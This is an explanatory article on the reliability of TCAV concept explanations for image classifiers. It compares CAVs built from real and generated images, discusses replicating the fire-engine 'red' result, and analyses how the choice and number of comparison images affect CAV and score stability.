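The researchers computed CAVs as differences of means at two late layers in each of VGG-16, ResNet-50-V2, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt. They contrasted the real and the generated images with the same comparison images, so only the source of the concept images changed. Sharing the comparison images also makes the two CAVs slightly more similar, because any quirk of those images affects both. The researchers used both standard TCAV and Visual-TCAV, a variant that averages each channel over all positions and scores the size of a concept's influence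 instead of only its sign.

For Visual-TCAV, the main paper by Astolfi and colleagues reports an average cosine similarity between CAVs from real and generated images of 0.54 for Flux, 0.54 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. For standard TCAV, the 41 values in the supplement average 0.44 for Flux, 0.45 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.53 for Stable Diffusion. Standard TCAV is more sensitive to location, which may explain its lower averages.

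These averages are much higher than the 0.09 for ADE20k and Pascal, but they don't show that generators are a safer source than a second photograph collection, because the two studies used different classifiers, layers, networks and concepts, and only one kept the comparison images fixed.

Similarity varied widely between concepts. With Visual-TCAV, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 for "waffled", depending on the generator, and from 0.40 to 0.50 for "metal". With standard TCAV, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 for "waffled" and from 0.28 to 0.41 for "metal". "Fin" had the lowest similarities, at 0.08 to 0.12. A fin can belong to a shark, a goldfish or a surfboard, and a prompt that contains only the word "fin" doesn't specify which.

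In an earlier study from the same research group, *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, Borrego and colleagues (2025) concluded that generated images can produce faithful CAVs, particularly for simple concepts such as textures. The newer figures support this only in part. Averaged over the three generators, the standard-TCAV similarity was 0.53 for concepts from the texture dataset, 0.53 for objects from ImageNet, and 0.42 for materials.

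Campi and colleagues also fine-tuned a generator on a few real images, which can raise the similarity a great deal. For "pen", the similarity was 0.32 with the plain version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.93 with what appears to be the fine-tuned one. For "cast iron", it rose only from 0.52 to 0.54. However, a fine-tuned generator is no longer an independent source, because it learns to imitate the real images, including their backgrounds and typical composition. Its agreement with them is therefore weak evidence that either set isolates the concept.

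### Generated images agree with each other

Astolfi and colleagues also compared CAVs within each source by training one on each of two non-overlapping subsets of images of the same concept. The similarity between the two CAVs rose as the subsets grew, and at every size it was higher for generated images than for real ones. Generated images were also more similar when measured with CLIP, a separate network that represents images and text in a common space. The average similarity within a concept was 0.74 for the real images and between 0.86 and 0.91 for the generated ones.

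The researchers take this as a sign that the generators fail to capture the diversity of real concepts. Uniform concept images give a more stable CAV, so a TCAV user who judges an image source by how stable its CAVs are would prefer generated images, even if all the striped ones share a look that real striped things don't have.

### What a similarity implies for the score

A cosine similarity compares two directions, whereas a TCAV score also depends on the gradients of the class images. Suppose the angle between two CAVs is θ. An image gets a different sign from each CAV only if its gradient has a positive product with one and a negative product with the other. In the plane that contains both CAVs, the gradients that do this fill two wedges, each with an angle of θ. If the gradients pointed in random directions, the share of images with different signs would be

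$$\frac{2\theta}{360^\circ} = \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}$$

A similarity of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of 35 degrees, and the signs would differ for 19% of the images. They would differ for 41% at a similarity of 0.28, and for 47% at 0.0875, the similarity in the ADE20k and Pascal comparison. For two unrelated directions, the figure is 50%.

Real gradients of one class, such as zebras, point in broadly similar directions rather than random ones. If all the gradients fall into one wedge, the score jumps from 0 to 1 even when the angle is small. If they all lie outside the wedges, the two scores are equal however large the angle is. The invented red patches and red vehicles had a similarity of 0.71 and scores of 0.4 and 1.0. Equal scores can also hide disagreement, because images that switch from positive to negative may cancel out images that switch the other way.

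Astolfi and colleagues report standard TCAV scores as well as similarities in their supplement, so we can see how this works in practice. Each score is an average over the four networks and two layers.

| Concept and class | Generator | Cosine similarity | TCAV score, real images | TCAV score, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard print, leopard | GPT-Image-1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Leopard print, leopard | Flux | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
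| Waffled, waffle iron | Stable Diffusion | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Metal, waffle iron | Flux | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Spotted, dalmatian | Flux | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Striped, zebra | Stable Diffusion | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Woven, overskirt | Flux | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

The "metal" CAVs trained on Flux images pointed in a rather different direction from those trained on real images but gave the same average score. The Flux "waffled" CAVs were very similar to the real ones, yet their score was 0.13 higher. "Leopard print" looked essential to the class with one generator's images and irrelevant with another's.

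There are 123 such comparisons, one for each combination of concept and generator. In the 15 with a similarity of at least 0.7, the average scores differed by a mean of 0.05 and never by more than 0.15. The mean difference was 0.15 for similarities between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.14 for those below 0.3. A high similarity was therefore a fairly good sign that the scores would agree, but below about 0.7 the similarity was of little use for predicting how far apart they would be.

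In 22 of the 123 comparisons between real and generated images, the average scores fell on opposite sides of 0.5. Some of these differences are small, as with "frilly" and GPT-Image-1 (0.47 and 0.51), but the effect of "woven" changed from strongly negative with real images to mildly positive with Flux images.

The scores behind these averages vary widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation for "metal" is 0.30 with real images and 0.44 with images from Flux. Both sources average 0.69, but real images could easily score higher than Flux images in some layers and lower in others. A user who works with one network and one layer may see a much larger difference than the one between the averages.

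Astolfi and colleagues used Visual-TCAV to measure the size of each concept's influence and report that scores from real and generated images differed by about 0.04 on average. That is large relative to the scores themselves, which average about 0.07 for real images. For stripes and zebras, the score was 0.195 with real images and 0.033 with images from Stable Diffusion. In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, the real and generated scores differed for each generator (p < 0.000001), but the test does not show which concepts were affected.

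### A fault of the method or different concepts

Suppose two sets of images for "red" give scores of 0.4 and 1.0. One interpretation is that red exists independently of the pictures, which are only a sample of it, so both scores estimate the same quantity, the network's sensitivity to red. At least one estimate must then be badly wrong, and a method that produces such errors without warning is unreliable.

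Alternatively, the pictures define the concept. In that case, the flat patches and the red vehicles define two different concepts with the same name. Each score is correct for its own concept, so the difference between them doesn't need fixing.

Kim and colleagues make statements that support both views. They write that concepts are "defined using sets of example input data", and they present the freedom to define concepts this way as a main advantage of TCAV. But they tell the user to choose examples that "represent this concept", which assumes that the concept exists apart from the examples. They also suggest sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV to reveal biases in the example images. When they sorted striped pictures with a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. Looking for bias makes the same assumption, because a set of pictures can only be biased relative to something outside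 the set.

If the sources disagree because of ordinary sampling error, adding images should bring their CAVs together, but if each source has its own concept, each source's CAVs should converge on a different direction. The results of Astolfi and colleagues fit the second explanation better, since CAVs from the same source grew more alike with more images, while those from the full sets of real and generated images remained clearly different. In the mathematical model of Schnoor and colleagues, changing the source changes the distribution of CAVs, and drawing more images from one source doesn't produce the other's distribution.

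This rules out sampling error as the whole explanation, but the scores could still be biased. A biased measurement can also give stable scores, and averaging more of them won't remove the bias. Researchers need evidence about the concept that doesn't come from the concept images to tell whether the measurement is biased or the image sources represent different concepts.

In one experiment, Astolfi and colleagues used GPT-Image-1 to erase the concept from the class images, for example the grass from pictures of golf balls. If a CAV represents grass, the importance of grass should then fall. The Visual-TCAV score fell by an average of 0.031 with CAVs from real images, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with CAVs from generated images. The researchers took this to mean that the generated images failed to capture the same meaning as the real ones.

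The difference mostly disappears when the drops are measured relative to the starting scores. In Astolfi and colleagues' supplement, the scores before the erasure average 0.071 for real images and 0.032 to 0.043 for generated ones. The scores therefore fell by about 44% with real images and about 37% to 41% with generated ones. These figures give little reason to conclude that the real images represented the right concept and the generated images the wrong one.

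The view that the pictures define the concept makes TCAV almost impossible to refute. The skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on microscope lenses and was never trained on images with timestamps, but "timestamp" could still look important. A defender could reply that the images defined "timestamp with a lens", and that the classifier does respond to that. The score would then be correct, but for a concept that nobody meant to test.

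A set of pictures doesn't define a concept on its own either. Given fifty images of red things, whether another picture counts as red still depends on the linear classifier, the comparison images and the layer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that TCAV scores depend strongly on the layer, even when the concept images stay the same. If using different images meant testing different concepts, using different layers would too, and the meaning of "red" would change from layer to layer.

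Philosophers distinguish a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which is what a person knows when they apply it correctly. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that TCAV users supply only part of the extension, which is compatible with many meanings. Photographs of ripe tomatoes fit "red", but they also fit "round", "edible" and "shiny". Räz gives the example of a network that responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. He says TCAV has an advantage over methods that use a fixed list of concepts, because users can add as many and as varied examples as they like. However, he concludes that users still have only limited control over the meaning, and that this makes the method unreliable.

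His argument draws on both views and seems the most sensible position. The score does depend on the particular pictures, as the second view holds. But people use TCAV to learn about the meaning, so the gap between the pictures and the meaning is a real defect for them. Whether a disagreement between scores counts as an error depends on what the user claims. A conflicting score from red vehicles is compatible with the claim "This network responds positively to the direction from these comparison images to these 50 red patches", but not with the claim "This network relies on red to recognise fire engines".

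On either view, someone who wants to make the general claim will in practice need to test more than one source. If the images are a sample of red, the user has to show that the sample is representative, or use several sources and count the spread between them as part of the uncertainty. With scores of 0.4 and 1.0, that uncertainty would cover most of the scale. If the images define the concept, the user can keep both scores at full precision but has to describe the image sets instead of calling the concept "red". To call it "red", they would have to show that the result holds for every kind of image set that a reasonable person would accept as showing red.

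Räz similarly recommends comparing methods. He argues that if two independent methods detect the same concept, such as TCAV and a technique that generates images to activate a neuron, confidence in both should rise, though their agreement is never proof. The same reasoning applies to image sources, which should also be independent. Flat patches and photographs of red apples have little in common except their colour, so agreement between them would rule out many other explanations. Three generators given the same prompt are a weaker check. If they all tend to draw "red" as a glossy sports car, their scores will agree because of the car rather than the colour.

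## Replicating the published colour scores

The claim that an image classifier relies on red to recognise fire engines goes back to Kim and colleagues. They tested colours on GoogLeNet and the later Inception V3, and listed red for fire engines among the results that matched common sense, along with stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds. Testing whether this result holds for other red pictures would probably start with reproducing it, which is difficult because several choices that affect the score were never published.

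### What Kim and colleagues published

The fire-engine result is a bar chart of relative TCAV scores, so the comparison images for red show other colours. The chart covers all layers of GoogLeNet and the last three of Inception V3, with asterisks marking CAVs omitted for failing the significance test. It shows red as the important colour. The text gives no scores, so a replicator can check the order of the colours but can only estimate the scores from the bar heights.

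It is fairly easy to match the published order of colours by luck. With three rival colours, for example, red would rank first a quarter of the time by chance. Finding red first at several layers is weaker evidence than finding it first in several independent tests, because every layer processes the same images.

Kim and colleagues also published the accuracy of the linear classifiers used to derive their CAVs, measured on a held-out set one third the size of the training set. Accuracy for colours was high at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the later layers. The colour results show that the networks encode colour throughout, but not that they use it to recognise fire engines.

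In these charts, no non-linear step follows GoogLeNet's logits, which Kim and colleagues treat as a layer, or mixed10, the last of the three Inception V3 layers. A single CAV at either layer can therefore only score 0 or 1. If the bars are averages over runs, a bar of 0.7 at one of these layers would mean that about 70% of the runs scored 1, not that 70% of the fire engine images had a positive sensitivity to red. A replicator who trains one CAV there and gets 0 hasn't necessarily contradicted the chart.

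### What a replicator needs

| Detail | What Kim and colleagues report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GoogLeNet and Inception V3 | Which trained weights |
| Layer | All layers of GoogLeNet, last three of Inception V3 | Nothing |
| Source of the colour images | Three labelled datasets and an image search engine, for all concepts together | Which of these supplied the colours |
| Number of colour images | 30 per concept for the "dumbbell" class | The number for colours |
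| Comparison images | Relative TCAV, explained with textures | How many images of each rival colour |
| Class images | All inputs with the class label | How many fire engines, and from where |
| Linear classifier | Linear, with a held-out test set | Type, settings and random seed |
| Runs | "Typically 500" | The number for this chart, and what changes between runs |

The most serious gap is not knowing which example images were used. The datasets include ImageNet, Broden and a collection of labelled faces, and a search engine could return images as different as paint samples and sports cars for "red". The invented fire engine example showed how much the choice of images can affect the scores.

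The last row has a less obvious problem. Kim and colleagues describe their significance test for standard TCAV, where each run draws a new batch of random photographs. In relative TCAV, the comparison images are the pictures of the other colours, and there may be only one set of those. The runs could use different subsets of that set, different training and test splits, or only different random seeds. Each option would give a different spread of scores, which could change which CAVs the test excludes.

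The public code fills few of these gaps. Its README, also by Kim and colleagues, mentions colour among the concepts they tested but doesn't point to any colour images. The sample call sets the number of random experiments to 2, compared with 500 in the paper. Textures are much better documented. Captum's tutorial names the Broden folder that holds its texture images and refers readers to the TCAV repository for the same material.

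This makes zebras a useful first test. If a replicator's code ranks "striped" first for zebras with the public images, the network, gradients and sign convention are probably correct. A later failure with red is then more likely to come from the colour images or the way they were compared.

### The attempts so far

There seem to be no documented successes or failures in replicating the fire-engine scores, though someone may well have tried and described the result in a little-read student report or code repository issue thread. The lack of reported failures is weak evidence that the result holds up, because anyone whose scores didn't match would have to rule out many possible mistakes before publishing.

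The closest thing to a replication is Martin's 2019 Cambridge master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. It used a modified version of the official code and repeated the accuracy measurement for colours, but did not report a score for fire engines.

| | Kim and colleagues | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GoogLeNet and Inception V3 | Inception V3, with weights from the Keras library |
| Colour images | Source and number not stated | 50 per colour, from ImageNet |
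| Comparison images | Other colours for the scores, not stated for the accuracies | 50 random ImageNet photographs |
| Layers | All of GoogLeNet, last three of Inception V3 | Eleven, from mixed0 to mixed10 |
| Runs | Typically 500 | 5 |
| Accuracy for colours | High at every layer | Mean rarely above 0.9 |
| Score of red for fire engines | Highest of the colours | Not reported |

Martin considers the accuracies consistent with the original ones, but the agreement is loose, since "high" and "rarely above 0.9" could describe quite different numbers. One reason for the limit, according to the thesis, is that random photographs often contain the colour being tested, so some of the comparison images are examples of the concept. The colour images were not very pure either, because only one object in each had to show the colour. Comparing against images of other colours should reduce the first problem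 but won't remove it with pictures like these, because a photograph chosen for a green object may also contain something red.

The thesis does contain TCAV scores for stripes and zebras, which show what someone replicating the colour scores should expect from Inception V3. Each cell gives the mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets. The texture scores come from 25 runs. The random scores come from 10 runs that used two random sets of photographs in place of the concept images and their comparison images.

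| Layer | Striped | Dotted | Random CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4 | 0.61 (0.04) | 0.39 (0.05) | 0.51 (0.07) |
| mixed6 | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.51 (0.11) |
| mixed8 | 0.79 (0.07) | 0.29 (0.13) | 0.57 (0.21) |
| mixed9 | 0.51 (0.31) | 0.16 (0.32) | 0.56 (0.32) |
| mixed10 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.27) | 0.61 (0.50) |

"Striped" has the higher average at every layer, in line with the original result, even though Martin used random comparison images instead of other textures. But the gap is convincing only in the first three rows. At mixed9, a single run could easily put "dotted" ahead, and at mixed10 both textures look essential. The standard deviation of 0.50 for the random CAVs at mixed10 means that nearly every score is 0 or 1. For Inception V3, Kim and colleagues charted mixed8, mixed9 and mixed10, two of which are the noisiest layers in the table.

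An informal re-creation of Kim and colleagues' paper doesn't test the colour scores, because it uses no colour concepts. It trains CAVs in a vision transformer for the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and examines them with a second technique that breaks activations into simpler features.

I think one informal failure to replicate the published scores would count for very little if it consisted of a red score near 0.5 from one set of web images and two runs. The missing details listed in the table leave half a dozen explanations that are compatible with the published result. The failure would count for more if the same code had first reproduced the zebra result, and more still if red had scored lower than other colours with several image sets. A single success would also be weak evidence, because red pictures that happen to show vehicles could produce it.

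### What could explain a mismatch

If a replicator finds that blue scores higher than red, or that red scores 0.5, there are at least five possible explanations. It makes sense to start with the easiest to check.

Too few runs is the easiest cause to check, because only the number of runs has to change. At mixed9, the "striped" score had a standard deviation of 0.31 from run to run. If the runs are independent, the average of two such runs has a standard error of about 0.22, and the average of 500 has one of about 0.014. If red's average moves towards its place in the published order and settles there as runs are added, noise was the problem. If it settles somewhere else, more runs won't help.

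The network itself may differ, because "GoogLeNet" names a design, and different libraries distribute different trained weights for it. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* compared five independently trained networks that read heart recordings. It found that a link between a concept and a prediction could be statistically significant, pass a check for confounding, and still fail to reproduce after retraining from a different starting point. The same check can be applied to the fire engine scores by running the same image folders through two or more sets of weights.

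Some image libraries store the blue channel first and others the red, and mixing them up makes red fire engines blue. This mistake barely affects textures, so the zebra trial run may not reveal it, but looking at a few images in the exact form in which they enter the network will.

Using a different layer can also explain a mismatch. In the zebra scores, stripes appear to have no consistent effect if only mixed9 is examined, and dots appear to matter nearly as much as stripes if only mixed10 is. Nicolson and colleagues recommend creating CAVs at several layers for this reason. Computing the scores at all the published layers and comparing them layer by layer tests for this problem.

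Next come the comparison images. If the CAV is a difference of means, the effect of using random photographs instead of other colours can be written down exactly:

$$\bar a_{\text{red}} - \bar a_{\text{random}} = (\bar a_{\text{red}} - \bar a_{\text{other colours}}) + (\bar a_{\text{other colours}} - \bar a_{\text{random}})$$

The first bracket is the relative CAV before scaling. The second contains the features that images of the other colours share and random photographs lack. If the images are flat patches, flatness is one of those features, and it could lower the fire-engine score for every colour at once. To test this, the replicator keeps the red images and trains one CAV against random photographs and another against the other colours. If red ranks first only with the second CAV, the comparison images explain the mismatch.

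The concept images are the hardest to check, because nobody outside the original team can load the original set. Yet a single image can change the results. When Martin's thesis work added one zebra photograph, with stripes only in the middle of the frame, to the "striped" images, the score at mixed9 rose from 0.54 to 0.61. The number of zebra pictures that the linear classifier placed on the striped side rose from 44 to 136 out of 150. The classifier was a support vector machine, which is especially sensitive to unusual examples.

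In the thesis, "banded", a texture that most people would also call striped, scored 0 for zebras at mixed9. The network could be treating organic stripes and regular bands as different things, or the score could be noise, since scores for "striped" itself varied widely at this layer.

The practical check for red is to try several sets of example images while keeping everything else fixed. If red comes first with some sets and not with others, the choice of images is enough to explain the mismatch, although we still wouldn't know which kind Kim and colleagues used.

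The original result may also have been fragile, but a single failed replication can't establish this. The replicator would have to vary the choices that the original researchers could reasonably have made differently, including the images, the weights and the number of runs, and count how often red still comes first. If red nearly always comes first, the failed attempt was the exception. If red comes first only with one particular combination of choices, the published result was fragile even if every number in it was correct.

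The significance test behind the asterisks may have removed high scores for other colours, as it did for "dotted" and zebras. A replication that reports every colour at every layer may therefore show scores that rival red's but were left out of the original chart. Reporting the scores with and without the same test shows whether it accounts for the difference.

### Why colour is a hard test case

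Many objects have a typical colour, and a network that recognises an object may carry information about that colour even when the picture doesn't show it. Colour may therefore be a less simple concept than it looks, even though it needs no outline and anyone can check it by looking.

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether an object's typical colour can be predicted from a grey picture of it. They collected up to five pictures of each of 708 kinds of object and gave each kind one of ten typical colours, such as yellow for bananas. They turned the pictures grey and evened out the brightness, so that a classifier couldn't rely on yellow things being light. Then they passed the pictures through five vision encoders, which are networks that convert an image into activations for other systems to use, and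 trained linear classifiers on those activations to predict the typical colour.

The linear classifiers were tested only on kinds of object that they had not seen in training. For example, a classifier had to label a grey banana as yellow after training on grey lemons and daffodils but no bananas. At the best layer of each encoder, the classifiers were right for 40% to 44% of the objects, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. With the colours left in, accuracy was 33 to 40 percentage points higher.

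Chen and colleagues tested whether some trace of the real colour had survived the conversion to grey. They used pairs of pictures of the same object, one in its normal colour and one in a false colour. After conversion, the false colour was almost impossible to recover, but the typical colour could still be predicted from both pictures.

The predicted colours also followed the object identity represented by the encoder. A second linear classifier predicted the object, and for four of the five encoders, the predicted colour matched the predicted object's typical colour in roughly 55% to 65% of cases in the later layers. The predicted colour was correct less often than that, so in some cases the second classifier must have misidentified the object and the first must have predicted the typical colour of that wrong object. But the match is far from complete, and Chen and colleagues conclude that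 object identity explains only part of the colour signal. Texture, material and the layout of light and dark also survive the conversion.

The dataset includes 50 Pokémon, and the researchers favoured grey, brown and red characters when choosing them, so a classifier could do better by recognising cartoons. Since only 50 of the 708 kinds are Pokémon, this can account for a few percentage points at most.

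A CAV comes from a linear classifier trained to separate concept images from other images. If the "red" images are photographs of strawberries, tomatoes and post boxes, the classifier can separate them partly by features of typically red objects. Fire engines are also typically red, so moving a picture along such a CAV could raise the fire-engine output even if the network doesn't respond to red paint. ImageNet has a fire-engine class, so a replicator who collects red pictures there may accidentally include the class under study in the concept images.

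*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (2023) describes a related problem in networks trained to name the features of birds. The networks still predicted features of the bill after it had been removed from the picture, apparently using the rest of the bird. Bill colour was one of the features tested.

None of this proves that the fire-engine scores have the same problem. The five encoders that Chen and colleagues tested are all transformers, and much newer than GoogLeNet and Inception V3. In one family of encoders, accuracy on grey pictures rose from 41.8% for the smallest model to 48.0% for the largest, which is some reason to expect a weaker effect in a network as small as GoogLeNet.

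To test their own CAV, a replicator can convert held-out concept and comparison images to grey, even out the brightness, and run the "red" classifier on them. If it still separates the two sets well, it relies on something other than visible colour. Flat patches would pass this test because they all become the same uniform grey, but they may be far from anything in the network's training data. Photographs of the same objects recoloured in red, blue and green partly avoid both problems. Each object appears in every colour, so whatever the network encodes about the object independently of its colour cancels out in a relative CAV computed as a difference of means.

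## Choosing comparison images and measuring run-to-run variation

Suppose a user scores "red" for fire engines and gets 0.62 with photographs of cars and 0.71 with photographs of fruit. These scores show a difference between the sources if redrawing the comparison images moves each score by only 0.01, but not if it moves each score by 0.15 in either direction. The user therefore has to measure the variation within one source before comparing several. Before measuring it, the user has to choose the type of comparison images, because that choice determines what the score measures.

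### What to contrast the concept with

Nicolson and colleagues show how much the comparison images matter in a study of melanoma, a skin cancer. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a public collection of skin photographs to recognise melanomas, and it reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images. Their concept images came from a second collection, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts. The labels record whether a feature, such as streaks or vascular structures (visible blood vessels), is regular, irregular or absent. The researchers labelled three more concepts by hand (rulers, dark corners and dark borders), which have no medical meaning but could still influence the network. They used 70 images per concept and trained 30 CAVs for each.

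With random comparison images, the linear classifiers for the medical concepts were right only 50–65% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then switched to images labeled "absent" for the concept being tested. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, still well below the 80–90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

As in Martin's colour tests, some of the random pictures may have contained the concept. If a share *q* of the comparison images show it, even a perfect detector will be wrong about those, so its accuracy on equal numbers of concept and comparison images is 1 − *q*/2. An accuracy of 65% would require 70% of the random pictures to show the concept, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. For a difference-of-means CAV, the effect of such contamination is mild:

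$$\bar a_{\text{concept}} - \big[(1-q)\,\bar a_{\text{absent}} + q\,\bar a_{\text{concept}}\big] = (1-q)\,(\bar a_{\text{concept}} - \bar a_{\text{absent}})$$

If some comparison images happen to show the concept, the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction, provided that those images resemble the user's own concept images. Random errors then matter more because the difference between the two sets is smaller.

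The switch to "absent" pictures also changed which CAVs resembled each other. Nicolson and colleagues expected the CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures to be dissimilar, because the concepts are opposites. But their cosine similarity was 0.11, while "regular vascular structures" had a zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random comparison images. The researchers suspect it arose because both concepts had the same comparison images, which were pictures without vascular structures.

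A little algebra shows how that could happen. Let $p$ be the difference in average activations between pictures with vascular structures (half regular, half irregular) and pictures without any. Let $d$ be half the difference between regular and irregular ones. The two difference-of-means CAVs, before scaling, are $p + d$ and $p - d$, and their dot product is

$$(p+d)\cdot(p-d) = \lVert p\rVert^2 - \lVert d\rVert^2$$

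The CAVs are similar if the presence of vascular structures changes the activations more than their regularity does, because both CAVs then mostly represent presence.

Chance also contributes to the similarity, because both CAVs contain the same sampling error from the shared comparison images. Contrasting each of two random image sets with a third random set of the same size gives two difference-of-means CAVs with a similarity of about 0.5, although neither represents a concept. Similarities between CAVs that share comparison images are therefore not comparable with similarities between CAVs that don't.

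The TCAV scores did not reveal these problems. They looked similar with either type of comparison image, and many agreed across layers. Irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful scores, because one set barely separates the images and the other doesn't seem to represent its labels. Their conclusion about the second set may be too strong. A CAV for "vascular structures are visible" could still produce meaningful scores for that concept, even though labeling it "regular" would be a mistake.

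The CAVs for "dark borders", a non-medical concept, gave most weight to the top of the picture, so the researchers randomly flipped the images horizontally and vertically and retrained the CAVs. Accuracy improved for all three non-medical concepts, and more layers had significant scores. But "ruler" still scored above the random baseline at one layer and below it at another, although the accuracies at these layers differed by less than one percentage point.

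The melanoma study suggests three possible contrasts for a concept such as "irregular streaks":

| Comparison images | Question the score answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random skin photographs | Does the output rise when a picture moves from typical skin photographs towards these ones? | Anything else that is typical of the concept images can enter the CAV |
| Photographs with matching content but no streaks | Does the output rise when a picture of this kind gains irregular streaks? | The CAV may mostly represent streaks in general |
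| Photographs with regular streaks | Does the output rise when streaks become irregular? | The score doesn't show whether streaks matter at all |

The third type of contrast, which compares red with other colours, can test whether a network recognises red fire engines more readily than blue ones. To test whether adding red to a colourless picture helps, a user needs the second type, which compares red objects with grey versions of the same objects. It is best to choose the contrast before computing any scores, because a user who tries all three can pick whichever gives the answer they wanted.

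### Why more comparison images steady the CAV

Wenkmann and Garreau study how much a CAV varies when the user redraws the random comparison images. They keep the *n* concept images fixed and draw *N* comparison images independently from the training data. They measure variability as the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries.

The difference of means is the easiest case. The average of the concept images doesn't change, so all the variation comes from the average of *N* independent draws:

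$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ is the sum of the variances of the individual activations across the training images. Using ten times as many comparison images reduces the variance to a tenth, and so reduces the typical error to about a third.

Logistic regression has no such simple formula, but Wenkmann and Garreau prove that its variance falls at the same rate as *N* grows and *n* stays fixed. They make four assumptions:

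- The comparison images surround the average of the concept images in activation space, so no flat boundary through that average has nearly all of them on one side.
- The classifier's constant term $\alpha_N$ adjusts to the growing imbalance between the two sets, with $e^{\alpha_N}$ shrinking in proportion to 1/*N*.
- The CAV, written $\beta_N$, approaches a fixed vector $\beta_\infty$.
- Extreme activations are rare enough, which is always true if the activations are bounded.

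Under these assumptions, $\sqrt{N}(\beta_N - \beta_\infty)$ approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance, so the covariance of the CAV shrinks as 1/*N*. Fitting the classifier means solving an equation that contains a sum over all the comparison images, and the random errors in that sum partly cancel, much as they do in an average. The third assumption is important because the theorem shows how fast the CAV converges, but not that it converges.

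The researchers tested the result on four kinds of data. For images, they used the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" with ResNet-50 and several other networks. For tables, they trained a small network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts. For text, they tested a BERT-based sentiment classifier and the small language model SmolLM2 on film reviews, with lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts. For combined images and text, they used the models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. They trained 50 CAVs at each *N* from 10 to 300 and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

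They report that the variance fell roughly as 1/*N* everywhere, but "roughly" covers large differences. They fitted curves of the form *a*/*N* + *b*, in which *b* is variation that more comparison images don't remove. Their fitted values for an intermediate layer of ResNet-50 imply the following:

| How the CAV was found | Variability at *N* = 30 | Variability at *N* = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
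| Difference of means | 0.252 | 0.035 | 86% |
| Logistic regression | 0.357 | 0.126 | 65% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.588 | 0.498 | 15% |

With ten times as many images, an exact 1/*N* law would give a 90% reduction. The difference of means comes close to this, but the support vector machine, the default in the original implementation, shows little reduction. The percentages are more informative than the raw values because the methods may produce vectors of different lengths.

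In 2020, *Adversarial TCAV*, by Soni, Shah and colleagues, had already proposed two modifications to stabilise CAVs. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the first adds small adversarial perturbations to the concept examples, and the second makes the concept and non-concept directions more nearly perpendicular. Martin's Cambridge thesis had proposed the difference of means in 2019. According to a 2025 comparison by Schmalwasser and colleagues, it is about 46 times faster on average than training a classifier. Their variant, FastCAV, subtracts the average of all the images from the average of the concept images. This gives the same direction, because the average of all the images lies on the line between the concept and non-concept averages.

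In tests on the census data, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of the regularisation also affected the size of the run-to-run variation, while the classifier's random starting point made almost no difference. The number of comparison images that is enough for one layer or network may therefore be too small for another.

### Why the score can stay unstable

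As the CAV becomes more stable, the variance of each image's conceptual sensitivity also falls as 1/*N*. But the TCAV score depends only on the signs of these sensitivities, and a sign can keep changing however small the variation becomes.

In this invented example, redrawing the comparison images changes each sensitivity by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for 50 comparison images and 0.01 for 5,000.

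| Average sensitivity of the class image | Chance of a positive sign, *N* = 50 | Chance of a positive sign, *N* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.02 | 58% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Adding comparison images eventually stabilizes the sign of the second image's sensitivity, but never the sign of the third's. A class might have ten images, six with an average sensitivity of 0.50 and four with an average of 0. If those four have similar gradients, their signs change together, because all the class images share one CAV in each run. The score is then 0.6 in half of the runs and 1.0 in the other half, so its standard deviation is 0.2 at any *N*. If the four signs changed independently, the standard deviation would be 0.1.

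Wenkmann and Garreau call such images borderline points. They report that in most of their settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant, even as the CAV became more stable. The level of that variance differs widely between settings. For the textures in ResNet-50 with logistic regression, their fitted curve levels off at a variance of 0.00134, or a standard deviation of about 0.04, which most users could accept. At one layer of the sentiment classifier, it levels off at about 0.15. With the difference of means at that same layer, it levels off near zero. A user can't tell in advance which case applies, so they have to measure the variation for each concept, class and layer.

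### One large run or many smaller ones

Averaging scores over several runs reduces their variation even when the signs for some images keep changing between runs. If the runs are independent and each score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of *s* scores has variance $\sigma^2/s$. In the ten-image example, averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.02. The average approaches 0.8, a score that no single run produces, because the four images whose signs change count as positive half of the time.

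The runs are independent only if each has its own comparison images. A user who draws 500 sets of 50 images from the same folder of 1,000 photographs will reuse each photograph about 25 times. The average score then approaches the score for that folder, which may differ from the score for another folder of random photographs.

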